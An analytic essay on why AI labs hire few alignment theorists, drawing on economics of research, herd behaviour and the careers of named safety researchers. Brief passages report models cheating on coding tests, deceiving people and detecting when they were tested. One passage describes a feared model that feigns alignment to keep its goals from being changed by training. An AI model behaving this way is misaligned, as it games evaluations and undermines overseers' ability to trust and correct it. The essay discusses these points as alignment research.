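Firms still do some research when they capture little of its benefit, because a small share of a large benefit can exceed the cost. Private companies spend $463 billion a year on research and development and the public sector $138 billion, according to *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some writers go further and deny that the state needs to make up any shortfall. One of them, Terence Kealey, argues that industry and philanthropy can support the research society needs, according to *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a hostile review in Issues in Science and Technology.

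### Why some firms pay for it anyway

In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (2009, first published in 1990), Rosenberg reports the common view that society gains more from basic research than the firms that fund it do, and asks why some firms still fund it. AcaWiki's summary of the essay gives several reasons. An established firm can wait a long time for a return. Some firms make basic discoveries by accident while doing applied work. Taking part in a research community may be the best way to keep up with its work. Where a government is the main customer, good research can persuade it that the firm is competent.

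Nelson describes how theory can come out of applied work. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realized that the existing physics was wrong or incomplete, and his work on a better theory led to a Nobel Prize. An AI lab could acquire some theory this way too, from an experimenter who wants to know why a training method works, and this wouldn't show up in the lab's job advertisements.

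A firm may also need a few scientists of its own to make use of other people's science. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) cites research showing that firms that do their own research and development are better at using outside information. A lab that wanted to use outside alignment theory would need somebody who could read it critically and knew the people who produce it, and two or three theorists might be enough. OpenAI may have brought in Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak for this reason, or for prestige. A lab could therefore employ few theorists and still rely heavily on theory, getting most of it from elsewhere.

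### When American companies withdrew from science

These arguments show that a firm could neglect research that is valuable to the world, and there is good evidence that many firms did. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) studied 4,608 American companies that were listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2006, did research and development, and had at least one patent. It measured research by the 452,297 scientific journal articles with at least one author employed by the companies, and development by patents.

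Among companies that published, the average number of articles per year fell by about 60% over the period, while the average number of patents for the whole sample roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that did little science, but companies already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 articles a year to about 14 a decade later. The decline was largely in articles in the best journals and in the most cited articles. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

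Arora and colleagues then tried to find out why. If research had simply become more expensive, companies would have done less of it, but their existing scientific ability would have become more valuable, as existing houses do when building costs rise. If research had come to benefit companies less, both the amount of research and the value of that ability should have fallen, and the study found that both had. For companies with established research programmes, each article was associated with about $900,000 of stock-market value in the first decade of the study and about $295,000 by the end of the second. The value associated with patents showed no such decline.

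Acquisition prices are evidence against another possibility, that companies were doing as much science as before but publishing less of it. If they were, buyers should have kept paying for a target company's scientific ability. Arora and colleagues examined 26,884 acquisitions and found that in the earlier half of the period, a 10% larger stock of publications went with a purchase price about 1.7% higher. In the later half, publications added nothing to the price. Scientists at companies acquired from 1997 to 2004 also published about a third less after the takeover, whereas those at companies acquired earlier did not publish less.

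These companies had withdrawn from scientific research, but their inventions still drew on it. Scientific articles made up a growing share of the citations in their patents, and the average age of the cited articles stayed at about ten years. Someone who judged the worth of science by corporate hiring in those years would have concluded, probably wrongly, that it was becoming less useful for invention.

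Patent citations are a very imperfect measure of how much an invention draws on science, as Arora and colleagues concede. They also don't show whether companies' own research had become less useful to the companies themselves. But the study's evidence makes it fairly plausible that profit-seeking firms would pass over research even when their managers understand its value.

The research seems to have moved elsewhere. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (2018), by the same three economists, reports that research fell from 28% of American corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Companies also came to cite fewer of their own articles and more outside ones in their patents. Large firms funded some of that outside work through university partnerships, contracts and investments in start-ups.

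They also built a model of the choice between research inside and outside the firm. In it, a firm may do too much research itself because it would have to share the profits of cooperation. Or it may rely too much on start-ups because it can profit from marketing one of several similar inventions when society needs only one of them. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2019), by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, adds that the division of labour may have increased the volume of university science but slowed its conversion into new products, at least for a time. Alignment theory from outside the labs could be similarly slow to affect how anyone trains a model.

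The comparison with the labs is weakened by the fact that Arora and colleagues contrast research with development, and by their measure most empirical alignment research is research too. Labs publish many of their experiments, and rivals can read them for free. For the capture explanation to work, a lab must keep noticeably more of the benefit from a published experiment than from a published proof. It may well do so, because experimenters also produce code, tools and detailed knowledge of the lab's own models, which rivals don't get from the paper. A theorist's main product is usually the paper. But any estimate of how much difference this makes would be a guess.

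### What OpenAI pays others to do

OpenAI has said which alignment research it thinks belongs in a lab. On 19 February 2026, Business Today reported, the company said it would give $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. The project is UK AISI's alignment fund of more than £27 million, and it supports work in fields such as complexity theory, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science.

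OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the gift. The company concentrates on research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, or that must fit closely with building and releasing its products. Outsiders often can't do such work. But the company writes that labs "do not retain a comparative advantage" in "many kinds of useful inquiry". It wants independent teams to explore conceptual, theoretical and speculative ideas that may not suit any one organization's plans. It also wants research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as AI advances.

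Because of comparative advantage, a lab that employs better theorists than any university might still do best to leave theory to the universities, if the same money and management time would achieve more in experiments on frontier models. Theorists make little use of a lab's special resources. Google DeepMind's safety team applies similar reasoning when it chooses projects for outside collaborators. If labs divide the work this way, they will employ few theorists however valuable theory is.

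The capture explanation does not fully account for this. A firm that cared only about the benefits it could keep would be reluctant to hire theorists, but at least as reluctant to fund outside researchers who will publish their results. The grant therefore suggests that OpenAI either expects to gain from the research even though everyone else will too, or gave the money for another reason.

That other reason could be goodwill. The grant is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the recipient is a government body whose good opinion is useful to an AI developer. Even a company that thought theory worthless might have made the gift and published much the same explanation. By its own account OpenAI has no influence over which projects receive money, so the grant doesn't reveal which kinds of theory it favours, if any. (UK AISI had already vetted the proposals.)

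At the salaries OpenAI advertised in June, its $7.5 million grant would cover a year's basic pay for between 17 and 30 alignment researchers. The fund typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's share could support from about five large projects to more than a hundred small ones. If at least half of them are theoretical, OpenAI may have paid for more alignment theory through this grant than it does through its payroll.

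The wording of the announcement also fits a company that has doubts about theory, because it presents outside research partly as a precaution in case the main approach fails. People insure against events they consider unlikely, and they try to keep the premium low. OpenAI could think theory has a one-in-ten chance of proving essential and still consider $7.5 million about the right amount to spend on it.

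Suppose, as a guess, that a company that saw value in theory would make such a grant with probability 0.4, and one that saw none would do so with probability 0.2, to help its reputation. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which is modest evidence against the low-value explanation. This evidence concerns OpenAI's opinion of theory, which could be mistaken.

### A lab that fears catastrophe

The capture explanation seems to fail for any lab that takes the danger of advanced AI seriously. A catastrophe would destroy the lab and might kill its staff, so the lab has its own interest in preventing one, even if the rest of the world benefits without paying. Kiesling (2006), in a discussion of public goods unrelated to AI, makes the general point that someone who gains enough from providing a good will provide it, however many others use it for free.

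Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is worth $500 billion to its owners, that a catastrophe would wipe out all of that value, and that a theorist costs $1 million a year in total. Hiring the theorist is worthwhile for the owners if a year's work lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 500,000, because a 500,000th of $500 billion is $1 million. Now suppose that the world as a whole would lose a thousand times as much as the lab. For the world, hiring the theorist is worthwhile even if the work lowers the probability by only one in 500 million.

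On these figures, capture explains why the lab turns down theorists whose effect lies between one in 500 million and one in 500,000, but not why it would turn down anyone with a larger effect. People who think alignment theory may be essential to survival usually have much larger effects in mind. If they are right and the lab agrees with them, it should be hiring theorists out of self-interest alone.

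Leaks to rivals matter less in this case as well. The firms Nelson and Arrow describe lose from leaks because a competitor can use the discovery to take their customers. But a lab that fears that a competitor's system could cause a catastrophe gains when the competitor adopts a better safety method, so it has a reason to give the theorem away.

Still, a lab could accept all of this and hire no theorists. Kiesling calls her own argument static, meaning it leaves out how people behave when they expect others to act. Suppose a research programme costs $20 million and would be worth $50 million to each of three labs. Each lab would gain by paying for it alone, but would gain more if another lab paid. All three may therefore wait, especially if they expect a government or a charity to fund it. Contributing to a shared fund is one way to avoid this, and OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project can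 be read as an example.

The calculation above compares a theorist's value only with the salary. If the lab is short of managers or office space rather than money, the theorist has to be worth more to it than the best available engineer. An engineer who gets a monitoring system working this year may also lower the risk of catastrophe, and may bring in revenue too. Because of this bottleneck, even a lab that cares only about safety can have a good reason to choose the engineer.

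The lab may also not believe that theorists would lower the risk by even one in 500,000. Its managers might be right about this or, according to the bias explanation, wrong. Or they may not fear catastrophe much, in which case the argument from self-interest doesn't apply and capture again explains a good deal. Capture is therefore strongest as an explanation for labs that care mainly about making current products reliable. It can also explain why a lab that sincerely expects AI to become dangerous is reluctant to pay for theory of slight or doubtful value. But if theory is as important as its advocates think, capture can explain that lab's reluctance only in combination with one of the other explanations.

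## Hiring choices as the judgement of informed insiders

A lab that fears catastrophe may still hire few theorists because its managers think theorists would barely reduce the danger. The managers may be wrong, but they know much more about the problem than most outsiders. If the labs' hiring reflects the judgement of well-informed people who badly want to get alignment right, that judgement deserves some deference, even from readers who can't check the reasons behind it.

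### What insiders know

Some of the people who lead alignment research at the labs know theory well. Jan Leike, a senior member of Anthropic's alignment team, has a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Evan Hubinger, who also leads alignment research there, co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" in 2019. His MATS mentor profile, *Evan Hubinger*, describes that paper as "very theoretical".

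Insiders also see evidence that outsiders don't. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls growing nervous in 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and deceiving people. He wrote his colleagues a memo about it that soon looked too gloomy. Anthropic was measuring misbehaviour with an automated auditor, an AI agent that tries to provoke another model into misbehaving while a third model judges the result. Scores improved markedly between the models of May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. While working on Opus 4.5, the company found and removed a set of training data that had made the model better at noticing when it was being tested. The final model noticed tests much less often and misbehaved much less. Outsiders can't run this kind of check because they don't have the training data.

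Insiders also have a personal stake in the outcome. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of disaster, Hubinger publicly backed part of the warning. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" that AI could kill people on a vast scale (Fortune, 2026). Someone who believes that has a strong reason to look for the research most likely to prevent it.

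All this should lower the probability that labs would hire as they do if theory were valuable, and the argument from hiring depends mostly on that probability. Suppose managers who couldn't follow a proof would pass over valuable theory 80% of the time. For managers who can follow it, have seen the unpublished results and fear the consequences of a mistake, 50% might be a better guess. If the probability that labs would hire this way when theory isn't valuable stays at 95%, a reader who starts from even odds would then give theory about a 34% chance of being valuable, compared with 46% using the 80% figure.

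But in a lab that mostly runs experiments, the insiders' extra knowledge is mostly of unpublished experimental results. Alignment theorists generally publish, so a professor can judge a theorem about as well as a lab manager can. The unpublished results also concern present models, and Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Commercial motives can also distort the judgement of informed, sincere people, as "Incentives, culture and short horizons inside the labs" discusses.

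### From proofs to experiments

Leike gave his reasons for leaving theory in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). When he began his doctorate, nobody knew what kind of system might lead to AGI, so he wanted to work on something general and timeless. He chose AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be producing its observations, then searches all possible sequences of actions for the one with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, but people can prove theorems about it. Leike proved that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on which universal computer its definition uses.

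Then deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, began to work. DeepMind's systems learned to play Atari games and beat a champion at Go. Leike wanted theorems about these systems, for example on how much training data a network of a given size needs. Theorists had such results only for simple problems in which a table can list every situation. If an approximation replaces the table, learning can fail even in examples with two situations. As Leike saw it, he could either develop the missing theory, which "many smart people have tried for a long time" to do, or switch to other tools.

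He says theory was still his comparative advantage, so he gave up an edge by switching. That makes his judgement more credible than the same advice from a lifelong experimenter. But he was judging how tractable theory was in the 2010s, and he didn't claim that a theory of deep learning would be useless if someone found one.

Another of his reasons has little to do with the merits of theory. He thought alignment researchers should belong to the project that builds AGI and "be a part of the action". He doubted theorists could make everything go well just by advising on algorithms. Someone could agree with all of this and still want theorists on the team. At the time, one of the three groups in DeepMind's technical safety team worked on incentive theory, which models what an agent would have reason to do in a given situation. Leike compared the company's approach to a portfolio, because nobody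 knew which line of research would succeed.

Hubinger's move from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to Anthropic is weaker evidence. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to be "closer to the action" because large language models were getting quite scary. He said that he was not giving up theoretical research and that his beliefs about AI safety had not changed much. He planned to split his time between theory and experiment, and expected working close to current models to help with both. A researcher who wants access to a lab's models will join the lab whether or not theory is valuable, so the move's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

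Hubinger's later writing shows how a lab can depend on theory and still want experimenters. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes several ways in which training could produce a misaligned model. Of these, he worries most about long reinforcement learning on tasks such as running a business. A model might become an agent with long-term goals of its own, then pretend to be aligned so that training would not change those goals. At the start of 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem. He and his co-authors first described the danger in 2019, and he thinks AI developers have still barely encountered it.

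Yet most of the research he recommends is experimental. He wants more interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and more "model organisms", which are deliberately misaligned models used in stress-testing. Experimenters are now in demand to investigate a danger that theoretical work identified.

### Christiano's move in the other direction

Paul Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory and once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to another mentor profile, MATS's *Paul Christiano*. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a system according to people's judgements of its behaviour. In 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the non-profit ARC. In *AMA*, an online question session held that spring, he said he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. For various reasons,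 he thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He said he would probably have left sooner if a colleague's departure hadn't put him in charge of the team.

Leike took over the team, so two people with theoretical doctorates had now led alignment research at the same company. Leike had chosen experimental work, while his predecessor went back to theory. An outsider who wants to defer to informed insiders has to decide which of them to follow.

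They disagreed less than their careers suggest. Christiano remained enthusiastic about teams that apply the best available methods to the latest models. He saw a reasonable chance that people would fail at alignment because they did poor work at the critical time, even if the problem turned out not to be very hard. If it did require big new ideas, someone at the labs would still have to test and adopt them. He also thought there was about a 50% chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align powerful systems, and believed that most people around him thought it unlikely. He found some agent foundations work helpful to his own thinking, though he would have preferred research aimed more directly at the problem. ARC's work also went beyond theory. METR's staff page *Paul Christiano* states that METR, which tests what AI models can do, began as an ARC project.

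His departure also illustrates a selection effect, a pattern created by which cases an observer gets to see. Suppose ten researchers who know theory join a lab, and after a few years four decide that theory is more promising and leave to pursue it. A poll of the remaining six would find unanimous support for experiment, although the original group was split six to four. Deferring to the labs' current staff therefore leaves out some of the best-informed people who disagree with them.

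In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he also joined the company's board, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. The appointment suggests that the Foundation values the judgement of someone who left OpenAI to do theory. It is little evidence of how much demand there is for theorists, since he will oversee the company's safety practices rather than prove theorems.

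### Cotra's case for experiment, and the reply

In a 2022 online discussion, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of AI takeover to be empirical, whether measured by hours worked or by credit for the result. Among researchers who shared her view of the problem, she tended to be more excited about those running experiments. She was sceptical of most of the alignment theory she had seen. The main exception was ARC's, and she disclosed that she was married to its founder.

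A commenter in the same discussion suggested that outsiders might underrate the experiments because the first steps look dull and a paper about them won't change anyone's picture of the problem. The experiments make the lab better at something it will need later. For example, a lab that trains AI models to criticise one another's output can catch problems that human reviewers miss, and could then safely use somewhat more capable models, including for alignment research.

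Critics replied that theory had identified the problem, and that nobody would be running alignment experiments without the earlier arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and that making it safe would be hard. One critic added that the empirical alignment research of the previous five years had mostly made AI more capable.

Cotra agreed that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a big difference, but she didn't expect them to end up with most of the credit. She compared them to founding chief executives, who often own about 10% of a company once it has grown large. She also distinguished theory that describes the problem from theory that tries to solve it. She thought the orthogonality thesis, which describes the problem by holding that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, had been far more valuable than logical inductors, a mathematical model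 of how a reasoner could assign probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved.

The reply refutes the view that alignment theory has never been worth anything, but not Cotra's claim, which was mainly about the work still to be done. However, Cotra also complained that many experimenters worked on difficulties she considered peripheral, because they didn't share her view of the problem. If she was right, conceptual thinkers still had the important job in 2022 of directing experiments at the central difficulties.

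### When a second expert adds weight

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He argued that counting the experts on each side can mislead, because some may simply be repeating others. If a guru's followers accept whatever the guru says, they will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs.

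A second expert's opinion adds evidence if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong, even if the two aren't completely independent. If the head of a second lab would agree with the first in 90% of cases when the first was right, and in 60% when the first was wrong, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If both figures were 90%, the ratio would be 1, and the second opinion would add no evidence.

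Goldman also recommended checking experts' track records. Leike says his memo was too gloomy. Hubinger and his co-authors argued in early 2023 that training a model purely to predict text would produce a predictor rather than an agent with goals, and Hubinger thinks events have largely confirmed this. Both men are judging their own predictions. Those predictions were also about how models behave, so we can't use them to judge how well the labs predict which kind of research will pay off.

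### Employers who copy one another

Two economics papers from 1992 show how sensible people who choose in turn can end up repeating the opinions of the first one or two. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Prior information gives A a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The person with the tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out that the first had a tip for A, which cancels their own tip for B, and so follows the prior information to A. Because the second person would have gone to A with either tip, the third learns nothing from that choice, is in the same position, and also goes to A. Everyone eats at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

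Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) introduced the term "informational cascade" in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* for situations in which people do best to follow those ahead of them regardless of their own information. To apply their model to hiring, suppose that employers decide one after another whether to recruit theorists or experimenters. Each carries out a private review that has a 70% chance of favouring the better choice, and each can see what earlier employers chose but not what their reviews found. An employer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. Theorists are the better choice, but the first two reviews favour experimenters.

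| Employer | Own review favours | Earlier choices | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Experimenters | None | Experimenters |
| Second | Experimenters | One for experimenters | Experimenters |
| Third | Theorists | Two for experimenters | Experimenters |
| Fourth | Theorists | Three for experimenters | Experimenters |

The third employer sensibly gives the two earlier choices more weight than its own review. The fourth realizes that the third would have hired experimenters whatever its review found, so only the first two choices are informative. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later employer. The cascade would continue even if every later review favoured theorists.

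With reviews that are 70% accurate, the formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues' paper gives about a 25% chance that a long line of employers settles on the wrong choice. A single employer relying on its own review would be wrong 30% of the time, so the later employers add very little accuracy. If 11 employers instead pooled their reviews and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time.

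The model also implies that an outsider should infer little from agreement among employers. If three employers each followed their own review and all hired experimenters, the likelihood ratio in favour of experimenters would be (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7. If they chose in sequence, the probability that all three would hire experimenters is 0.595 when experimenters are better and 0.195 when theorists are, a ratio of about 3.1. Adding a hundred more employers to the sequence leaves that ratio unchanged.

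Real labs probably aren't in a pure cascade. Staff at each lab read the others' papers, and people who change jobs know why a former employer made its choices. In the model, when people can see each other's evidence as well as actions, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes their behaviour. Labs can also change course after a bad decision, unlike the people in the restaurant queue. But a lab that employs no theorists won't find out from its own experience what they would have contributed, so this mistake would be harder to notice than most.

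### Three labs or little more than one

Opinions can be correlated without anyone copying, because people with the same training and the same friends tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* opinions are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two of them, once we fix the truth, is *ρ*. If each has error variance *σ*², their average has error variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent opinions has error variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

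*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If three labs' judgements are uncorrelated, they count as three independent judgements. At *ρ* = 0.3 they count as about 1.9, and at *ρ* = 0.7 as 1.25. At *ρ* = 0.7, adding more labs would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would count as only 1.43.

Suppose that one lab's preference for experimenters has a likelihood ratio of 2 against theory being valuable. A reader who starts at even odds would then put the chance that theory is valuable at 33%. Three independent labs with the same preference would have a combined ratio of 8, which lowers the chance to 11%. If the three labs' opinions are so correlated that they count as only 1.25 independent ones, the combined ratio is about 2.4 and the chance is 30%.

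Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for the labs, but they have plenty in common. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Christiano led the research for the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, whose co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind included Leike, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Legg and Leike both wrote their doctorates under Hutter.

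Staff have kept moving between the labs since then. Leike has worked at all three. Hubinger worked at OpenAI before MIRI and, in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), expected to keep collaborating with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Andrea Vallone, who founded a safety research team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in early 2026 and reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google DeepMind, joined Anthropic in 2025, initially for a year, according to Carlini's *Career Update*. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Coxon did research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. These are examples rather than a count, and most involve moves to Anthropic, so they are weaker evidence of how closely Google DeepMind's views follow the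 others'.

The labs also recruit from the same places. MATS fellows can learn from OpenAI staff, Hubinger or Christiano, and then apply to any of the labs. Employers rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, so people who already share the prevailing view of good research probably have an advantage.

These ties make each lab's judgement better informed, but they also reduce the number of separate judgements. Leike has had access to unpublished results at three companies, which makes his opinion worth more. But if he helps to shape hiring at one lab after another, an outsider should count his opinion only once.

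Cotra's opinion is a useful addition because no lab employed her when she gave it. It still isn't fully independent, because she is married to a former head of alignment research at OpenAI.

### Signs of separate judgement

The best evidence that the labs reached their view independently would be that each had tried theory and judged the results for itself. DeepMind's incentive theory group and Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI were trials of a sort. An account of what each company learned from them would be more useful evidence than many more job advertisements. If each company was disappointed by its own trial before it heard about the other's, their agreement would count almost as much as two independent judgements.

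Similar hiring choices are also stronger evidence if labs make them for different reasons, and there is some evidence that they do. Google DeepMind's safety team seems to rely more on conceptual arguments than its rivals do, yet it too wants skilled engineers. Labs that start from different assumptions and reach similar requirements are less likely to be making the same mistake. A similar hiring pattern at a developer whose founders and staff had no ties to the three labs would be stronger evidence still.

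Banerjee points out that before people in his model knew their places in the queue, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. A funder could try something similar by asking the research leads at each lab to write down, before they confer, what they think another theorist would add and why. Even if the leads' estimates and reasons closely agreed, that might only reflect shared training, so the funder would also need to ask what evidence each lead had relied on.

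The labs' reaction to a change in fashion would also help show whether they copy each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasize that cascades rest on so little information that a small piece of public news can reverse them. If one lab hired a group of theorists and its rivals did the same within months, before the group had produced anything, the rivals would probably be copying, whereas if they waited to see the group's results, they would probably be judging for themselves.

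## Incentives, culture and short horizons inside the labs

Well-informed researchers can make the same mistake if their employer rewards one answer more than another. If the bias explanation is right, alignment theory is valuable but the labs underrate it. A lab might prefer views of alignment that let it keep racing toward AGI, its staff might habitually trust experiments more than arguments, or it might not look far enough ahead for slow research to seem worthwhile. Each cause needs its own evidence, and looking only a few years ahead is not always a bias.

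### A lab chief with two advisers

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth describes the incentives through an imaginary lab chief called Sam. Sam wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. He may want one only for political cover, or he may be sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own rationalizations. He consults two clever safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. If Eliezer is right, alignment is very hard and nobody can race and stay safe. Someone who reads Paul's view loosely could conclude that racing is sometimes good. Sam makes Paul's view the company's official one and keeps racing. The version that spreads through the lab supports racing even more than Paul's actual view does. The names clearly refer to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, though Wentworth claims to have picked them for no particular reason.

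Sam chooses a view of the problem, which affects whom he hires, but he never compares theorists with experimenters. If ordinary methods will probably work on each new model, the lab needs people who can apply them, but if alignment depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, it needs people to look for them, and perhaps should stop building in the meantime.

An invented example shows how much this could reduce the share of theorists a lab hires. Of 100 equally good applicants, 60 think racing is incompatible with safety, and 30 of them are theorists. The other 40 don't object to racing, and 10 of them are theorists. Theorists make up 40% of all applicants. If the lab hires only from the 40 who don't object, theorists make up 25% of its recruits, even though the lab didn't penalize anyone for doing theory. For the share to fall to 5%, only two of those 40 could be theorists. If theorists objected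 to racing as often as experimenters did, their share would stay at 40%.

So Wentworth's account works only if theory and opposition to racing go together, and often they don't. The real Christiano went back to theory after leaving OpenAI. A proof that a training method was safe would give a racing lab a strong reason to proceed. Even work on agent foundations doesn't necessarily lead to caution. Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research at the labs, that as he understands it, MIRI thought people probably couldn't align AI built by ordinary methods, and used this to justify trying to build AGI itself. Evan Hubinger considers alignment a hard, unsolved problem, but he mostly recommends experiments. A lab that wants to race has a motive to avoid hiring anyone likely to tell it to stop, whether they work on theory or experiments.

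### From Christiano's ideas to ChatGPT

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the field turned toward what he calls pragmatic alignment. He says researchers came to accept almost any argument that a project would do good on balance, and rarely challenged people who misused such arguments. Christiano had expected "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence, and wanted to find ways to align it. Ngo thinks this forecast has largely proved correct.

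Events at OpenAI then resembled Wentworth's story in some ways. Dario Amodei, who worked there at the time, pushed for larger language models, arguing partly that they would help alignment research. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this inside the company. But Ngo can find no public criticism from him, so Christiano's reputation lent support to a strategy he disagreed with. Later, a colleague presented WebGPT as an alignment project. It let a model browse the internet, and a model that can look things up might be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

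Ngo doesn't think this required much conscious dishonesty. People can nearly always imagine some future in which their project reduces the danger, and money, prestige and closeness to power make that future easier to believe in. He includes himself, since prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also once downvoted a forum post on criticism of AGI companies, and thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

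His evidence for biased motives has a gap, though. He writes that the published work on learning from human feedback differs very little from what a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done. If sincere safety researchers would have done the same work, we can't tell from it which motive was behind it. Sam Marks, who leads research on scalable oversight at Anthropic, commented under the essay that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He also expects almost any progress on alignment to make AI more profitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. The real Yudkowsky had praised an OpenAI experiment in which researchers measured how far they could push training on human feedback before it broke down. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo moved slightly toward thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet.

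This history shows that incentives affected which projects people called alignment. That makes it more plausible that incentives also affected hiring, but it doesn't prove it, and the history includes no example of a lab turning down a theorist.

The pressure may not come from the top, either. Another commenter under the essay, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, recalls that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. The resistance came from middle layers of the organization that didn't understand the technology well, and changing the policy took months of internal advocacy. Things improved as supporting safety became good for people's status. This suggests that a company's incentives can change within a few years, and that a chief executive's private opinion is a poor guide to them.

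Defenders of the labs reply that safety teams largely choose their own research, as Google DeepMind's did in early 2025. Marks says Anthropic's leaders are reasonable and respond to good arguments when safety staff ask for something. He admits that if they have fooled him, they would probably fool a newcomer too.

This reply is strong against the idea that executives veto theory project by project. It is weaker against Wentworth's argument, in which a lab's chief selects people before any projects are chosen. If the chief appoints a research lead whose views he finds convenient, and the lead recruits people who agree, everyone on the team can choose their projects freely and still produce little theory.

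### A belief in experiments

Anthropic has believed in experiments since it began. In its first research paper, which Ngo quotes, it complained that much alignment research was about very specialized systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was "rather speculative and theoretical". It argued that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so, and that researchers lost theirs when large language models gave them general, highly capable AI systems to study.

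Anthropic expresses the same belief in its advertisement for alignment researchers, where it predicts that the AI research with the most impact will be "big science". The company works as one team on a few large efforts and prefers these to "smaller and more specific puzzles". That rules out a common way of doing theory, in which one or two people work on a narrow question for years. The advertisement also lists earlier research that the team is continuing, including GPT-3, scaling laws (which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power) and learning from human preferences. These were large experiments that worked, so the founders had good reason to want more of them.

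A belief can outlast the reasons for it if staff prefer recruits who share it. Suppose one researcher in ten at a lab is a theorist, while half of its applicants are theorists and are as good as the others. Each applicant needs the approval of four interviewers picked at random. Interviewers approve half of the applicants of their own kind and a quarter of the rest. A theorist therefore has a 27.5% chance of approval from each interviewer (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25), and an experimenter has a 47.5% chance. About 0.6% of theorists and 5.1% of experimenters pass all four interviews. Theorists make up roughly 10% of the recruits, so the lab's composition stays the same.

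If the lab had started with nine theorists for every experimenter, the same process would have preserved that ratio instead. This result depends heavily on the need for unanimous approval. With only one interviewer per applicant, 37% of recruits would be theorists, and the staff would gradually become half theorists. A mild preference for similar people therefore preserves a founding belief only if something amplifies it, such as the unanimity rule.

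An outsider who knew only that 10% of the staff were theorists couldn't tell this lab from one where theorists really were less useful and both kinds of interviewers were right to reject them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that the belief in experiments is correct, because alignment will probably advance through them, as deep learning has. The essay applies this even to Christiano's mathematical research, which it discusses with respect and a good deal of doubt.

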